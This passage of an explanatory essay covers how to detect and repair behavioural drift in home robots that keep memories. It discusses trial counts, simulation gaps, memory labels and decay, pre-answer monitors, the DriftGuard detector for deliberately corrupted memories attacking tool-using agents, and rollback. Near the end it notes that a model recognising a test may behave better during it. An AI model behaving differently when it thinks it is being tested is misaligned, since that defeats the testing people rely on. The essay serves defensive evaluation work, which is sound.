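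The tester also has to repeat the runs, as in the pill-box replay. Running 40 probes 15 times each gives 600 results, enough to estimate the failure rate on those 40 situations fairly well. The results give no information about situations the probes don't cover, such as a new design of pill packaging.

### Why it takes about 590 trials

By convention, a test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed (the significance level) and detect a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time (the power). If the failure rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average is $\bar p$, the number of independent trials needed per snapshot is about

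$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For a rise from 2% to 5%, the formula gives about 590 trials per snapshot, or 1,180 for the pair. Larger differences need fewer trials. *Physical AI* gives a figure of 356 trials per version to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%, and the same formula reproduces it.

A robot that fails 5% of the time has a 13% chance of showing no failures in 40 trials ($0.95^{40}$). Al-Tawaha and colleagues could use 40 probes because they chose ones on which memory often caused problems.

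Physical trials are slow. The phone-packaging robots described earlier made an attempt about every four minutes, and at that pace 590 trials would take 39 hours per snapshot, with a person resetting the scene each time. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot researchers often have to rely on only 10 to 60 trials. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 17%.

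The trials may also not be independent. According to *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, each job in a continuous run depends on how earlier jobs left the scene. A robot that knocks over a box in its third job may fail the fourth and fifth as a result. If each run has ten jobs and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the tester needs $1+9\times0.1=1.9$ times as many trials, or about 1,120 per snapshot.

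Snyder and colleagues reduce the number of trials by letting the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their method could be adapted to detect drift by running the old and new snapshots in pairs and keeping a score that starts at 1. With a fixed stake of 0.5, the tester multiplies the score by 1.5 when only the new snapshot fails and by 0.5 when only the old one does. If the new snapshot is no worse, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks it. Eight pairs in which only the new snapshot failed would be enough to reach 20, since $1.5^8\approx 25.6$. The published method adjusts the stake as results arrive. On data that included more than 4,500 physical robot trials, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests.

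Part of that saving came from grading each attempt instead of marking it as a pass or a fail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. Grading would suit a probe that measures how close the robot's hand comes to a person. It would help less with a probe that checks whether the robot brings someone the right pills, because there are few useful grades between right and wrong.

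The tester can often check for mistakes like that one without moving the robot. The model chooses a box before the motors start, so the tester can give it the request, stored camera images and retrieved notes, and record its choice. At ten seconds each, 590 such trials take about an hour and forty minutes. Detecting changes in how the robot moves still requires a physical robot or a simulator.

### What simulation can miss

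*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared a cheap robot arm with a detailed simulation of it. Five AI controllers ranked in the same order in both, but the simulation overstated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. A constant error would cancel out when a tester compared two snapshots, but this one varied by 22 points between controllers, far more than the three-point rise the tester is looking for. Simulation can also understate success. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one controller stacked dishes successfully in every real attempt but only 34% of simulated ones.

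Two snapshots of one robot are more alike than five different controllers, so the error probably varies less between them. The tester would need real trials to find out how much less.

A simulator records the exact final position of every object, but in a physical test someone or something has to judge the result. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 automated judges had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 on a benchmark of robot manipulation. Suppose such a judge is right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures. A true rise from 2% to 5% would then appear as a rise from 24.1% to 25.7%, and detecting it would take about 11,000 trials per snapshot. For the pill boxes, scanning a barcode on each one would be much more accurate.

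Households are harder to simulate than tables of objects. *Learning to Live* lists sustained changes in the environment, natural human interaction and the long-term consequences of actions among the things simulators struggle to capture fully, and a home robot would drift under these same conditions.

### Labels and checks on new notes

How a robot should use a note can depend on the note's source. In the version of the pill-box accident where the neighbour asks for his own pills, the label "request from a visitor" would give the robot a reason not to apply the lesson to its owner. Such labels often get lost. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark that varied the authority of a statement's source but not the statement itself. When a system summarised its memory, it could keep the statement but lose whether it was a fact from the user, an observation or a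 standing instruction. Every summary written from a note therefore has to include the note's label.

A system can also check notes before storing them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory), which rejects any new note that contradicts a protected set of core facts. If those facts included "the man keeps his tablets in the bathroom", the check might have rejected the ambiguous note about the kitchen shelf. But it would also reject a correct note on the day he moved the tablets to the kitchen. The paper acknowledges that the problem of telling drift from a genuine update is still unsolved.

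### Expiry, separation and a reference record

SSGM also makes stored notes fade. A note's weight after time $t$ is

$$w(t)=e^{-(t/\eta)^{\kappa}}$$

where $\eta$ sets how quickly notes fade and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the decline. With $\eta=30$ days and $\kappa=2$, the weight is 0.78 after 15 days, 0.37 after 30 and 0.02 after 60. The system archives or removes a note once its weight falls below a threshold. But $t$ counts from the last successful retrieval, so a bad note that the robot uses every week could stay fresh indefinitely. For facts about medicine, it would be safer to count from the last time somebody confirmed them.

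Separating memories by person addresses mix-ups when one machine serves several people. In SSGM, the system checks who is asking before it releases a note. ECHO, the robotics company's memory system described by Qian and colleagues, narrows its search by person, robot and session before it ranks notes by relevance. A note filed under the neighbour's name would then not be retrieved for the older man's requests, as long as the robot had identified the right man when it wrote the note. To do that, the robot has to recognise guests, which reduces their privacy.

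The last storage measure in SSGM is a separate log of the robot's original observations, which can be added to but not altered. The robot works from a memory it can rewrite, and the system periodically corrects that memory against the log. If each rewrite adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total error after $T$ rewrites can reach $T\varepsilon$, but correcting the memory every $N$ rewrites keeps it near $N\varepsilon$. At ten rewrites a day, weekly correction limits the accumulated error to that of 70 rewrites, compared with 3,650 after a year without correction.

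The calculation assumes that each correction removes nearly all the error, which is hard to achieve. The log may contain a wrong caption, and it keeps the material that the neighbour wants erased. Qian and colleagues warn that auditability should not become a reason to keep sensitive records indefinitely.

None of this is a tested defence against drift. SSGM is a conceptual design with hypotheses for others to test. ECHO's results cover answering questions from stored text, but not physical action. It was right 56.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the widely used system mem0.

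### An alarm before the model answers

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that predicts whether the items a system has retrieved from memory will lead to an unsafe reply. It compares the names and details in the request with those in each item, and also uses the items' age and similarity scores. The researchers suggest that when the monitor raises an alarm, the system could remove the suspect items, answer without memory or ask someone to check, but they don't report how well these responses work.

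The monitor's recall, meaning the share of unsafe cases it caught, was 0.970 on the medical messages and 0.984 on the university ones. Its F1 scores were much lower, at 0.692 and 0.573. F1 combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}$$

This gives a precision of about 54% for the medical messages and 40% for the university ones, so roughly half of all alarms were false. The study also scored the monitor against an automated judge that too often identified memory as the cause.

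A larger share of the alarms would probably be false in ordinary use, where unsafe cases are rarer. If 30% of the medical test cases were unsafe, the monitor must have flagged about 35% of the safe ones. At the same rates, in a home where one request in a hundred was unsafe, it would flag about 36 of every hundred requests, and about one of those alarms would be correct. A robot that handled 50 requests a day would ask its owner about 18 questions, nearly all of them unnecessary. The monitor might do better on ordinary requests, but it would still make more sense to use it only before risky actions, such as handing over medicine.

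### Limits on what the robot can do

A fixed cap on speed or force, enforced outside the learned model as in PHILIA's gateway, doesn't depend on detecting drift because it applies whatever the robot has stored or learned. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a robot hand with an effective mass of 4 kg carries 2 joules at one metre per second and 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. An engineer can test the cap without knowing what is in the robot's memory, though the brakes and sensors it relies on still wear out.

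A speed limit would not have stopped the robot from delivering the neighbour's heart pills. A locked cabinet that the robot cannot open would have prevented the accident if the neighbour's box had been inside, but it would also have stopped the robot from fetching the older man's own tablets. Physical limits work best against dangerous actions that the robot never needs to perform.

### Testing a suspect memory

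After something goes wrong, an investigator can rerun the decision with and without one memory, as in the replay of the pill-box case. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, turned this comparison into a detector. Their system returns an agent to the moment before an action and runs it twice, once with its original memories and once with a single memory rewritten to remove any harmful instruction. It records whether the action changed, whether an attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded. It runs the comparison three times and takes the majority result.

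These replays are too slow to run before every action, so the team used the results to train a smaller model that estimates each memory's risk in advance. When the system rewrote the memories that this model flagged, the success rate of one kind of attack on a tool-using agent fell from 46.7% to 5.3%, and the agent completed 77.3% of its tasks, up from 47.7%. The defence added about 1.5 seconds per task.

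All the tests used software agents and memories that attackers had deliberately corrupted, so they don't show how well DriftGuard would detect ordinary experiences that gradually make an agent behave worse. False alarms are also a problem. On the hardest benchmark, about 4% of memories were harmful. The detector caught 55% of them at a setting that also flagged 10% of the harmless memories, so about four in five flagged memories would have been harmless.

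Changing one memory at a time can also miss the cause. If two notes both record that the pills are in the kitchen, the robot will still go there when only one is removed, so the comparison will wrongly rule out both as causes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture interactions between memories.

### Whether rollback restores the earlier robot

Rollback replaces the robot's current state with an earlier snapshot. If its behaviour changed once and stayed changed, the tester can find the last good snapshot by repeatedly testing the middle one and ruling out half of the rest. With 52 weekly snapshots, this takes at most six tests. Rollback then restores the robot's files from that snapshot, but the robot may still behave differently than it did at the time.

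One objection to rollback is that it also removes useful learning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, measured this loss in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks for a software agent. They planted faulty memories and identified them for each repair method. Their own method follows recorded links from a faulty memory to the conclusions and actions that relied on it, keeps anything with independent support, and reruns only what the answer needs. They then repeated the request to see whether the failure returned. The table's column for lasting repairs shows the share fixed at once multiplied by the share of those that stayed fixed.

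| Repair | Fixed at once | Failed again, of those fixed | Lasting repairs | Good memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 32.7% | 0% |
| Delete every memory the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19.3% | 78.9% |
| Let a language model choose what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 67.9% | 100% |
| Follow the links and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 62.6% | 100% |
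| Follow the links and rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78.0% | 100% |

Erasing everything fixed fewer than half the cases, so it is a poor substitute for correcting the memory. The selective method had the best immediate result, but letting a language model choose produced more lasting repairs. Rerunning nearly everything did best but took about four times as many model calls as the selective method. Rolling back to last month's memory would lose less than erasing everything, but it would still lose every good note made since then. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a gentler repair for software agents, in which suspicious memories gradually fade while useful ones grow stronger. With this method, a robot could still act on a suspicious note about heart pills before the note disappeared.

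Rollback can also restore personal data that somebody has had deleted. If the neighbour's images were erased in June, the May snapshot still contains them. As with any restored backup, the maker would have to apply later erasure requests again. It should then repeat the probes, because nobody has tested the old memory without the erased data. It should also repeat them if it keeps a recent security update while restoring old weights.

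The home will also have changed. The older man may have moved his tablets since May, and the restored robot would then look for them in the old place. In Wang and colleagues' tests, outdated memories were the hardest to repair, with 78.1% of the fixed cases failing again. Their method also can't undo irreversible effects outside the system, such as a pill that someone has swallowed.

A rollback doesn't reset people's expectations either. Suppose the robot had learned to remind the man about his evening tablet, and he stopped setting an alarm. If a rollback removes this habit, he is more likely to miss a tablet than he was before the robot learned it. The maker should tell the household what the rollback removed, and test each useful habit before restoring it.

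### Who should test a robot at home

The maker has the expertise and can compare thousands of robots. After a fleet update, it could collect the 590 trials by running a few probes on each of several hundred machines. Pooling trials doesn't work for drift caused by one household's memory, because no other robot has the same notes. To test for that drift, the maker would need a copy of the memory, which contains private details about the family and its visitors. The maker also has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong.

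The owner knows what the robot used to do and what he wants from it. But he can't run hundreds of trials, and he may not notice a change that happens slowly or affects only his guests.

It would be better for the robot to run planning probes on its own computer while it charges, using a read-only copy of its memory. At ten seconds each, 590 probes with the memory and 590 without would take a little over three hours. The maker could write most of the probes, and an independent laboratory could add others that the maker hasn't seen. All the probes should look like ordinary requests, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

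The owner could see the full results, while the maker and the laboratory received only failure totals. Even a single result can be revealing if the probe asks the robot to fetch heart pills. Tests of movement near people should mainly be done in a laboratory, with dummies and invented households. If the overnight results got worse, the owner could decide whether to let a technician examine the notes behind the failures. The neighbour should have a say before anyone opens the images of him.
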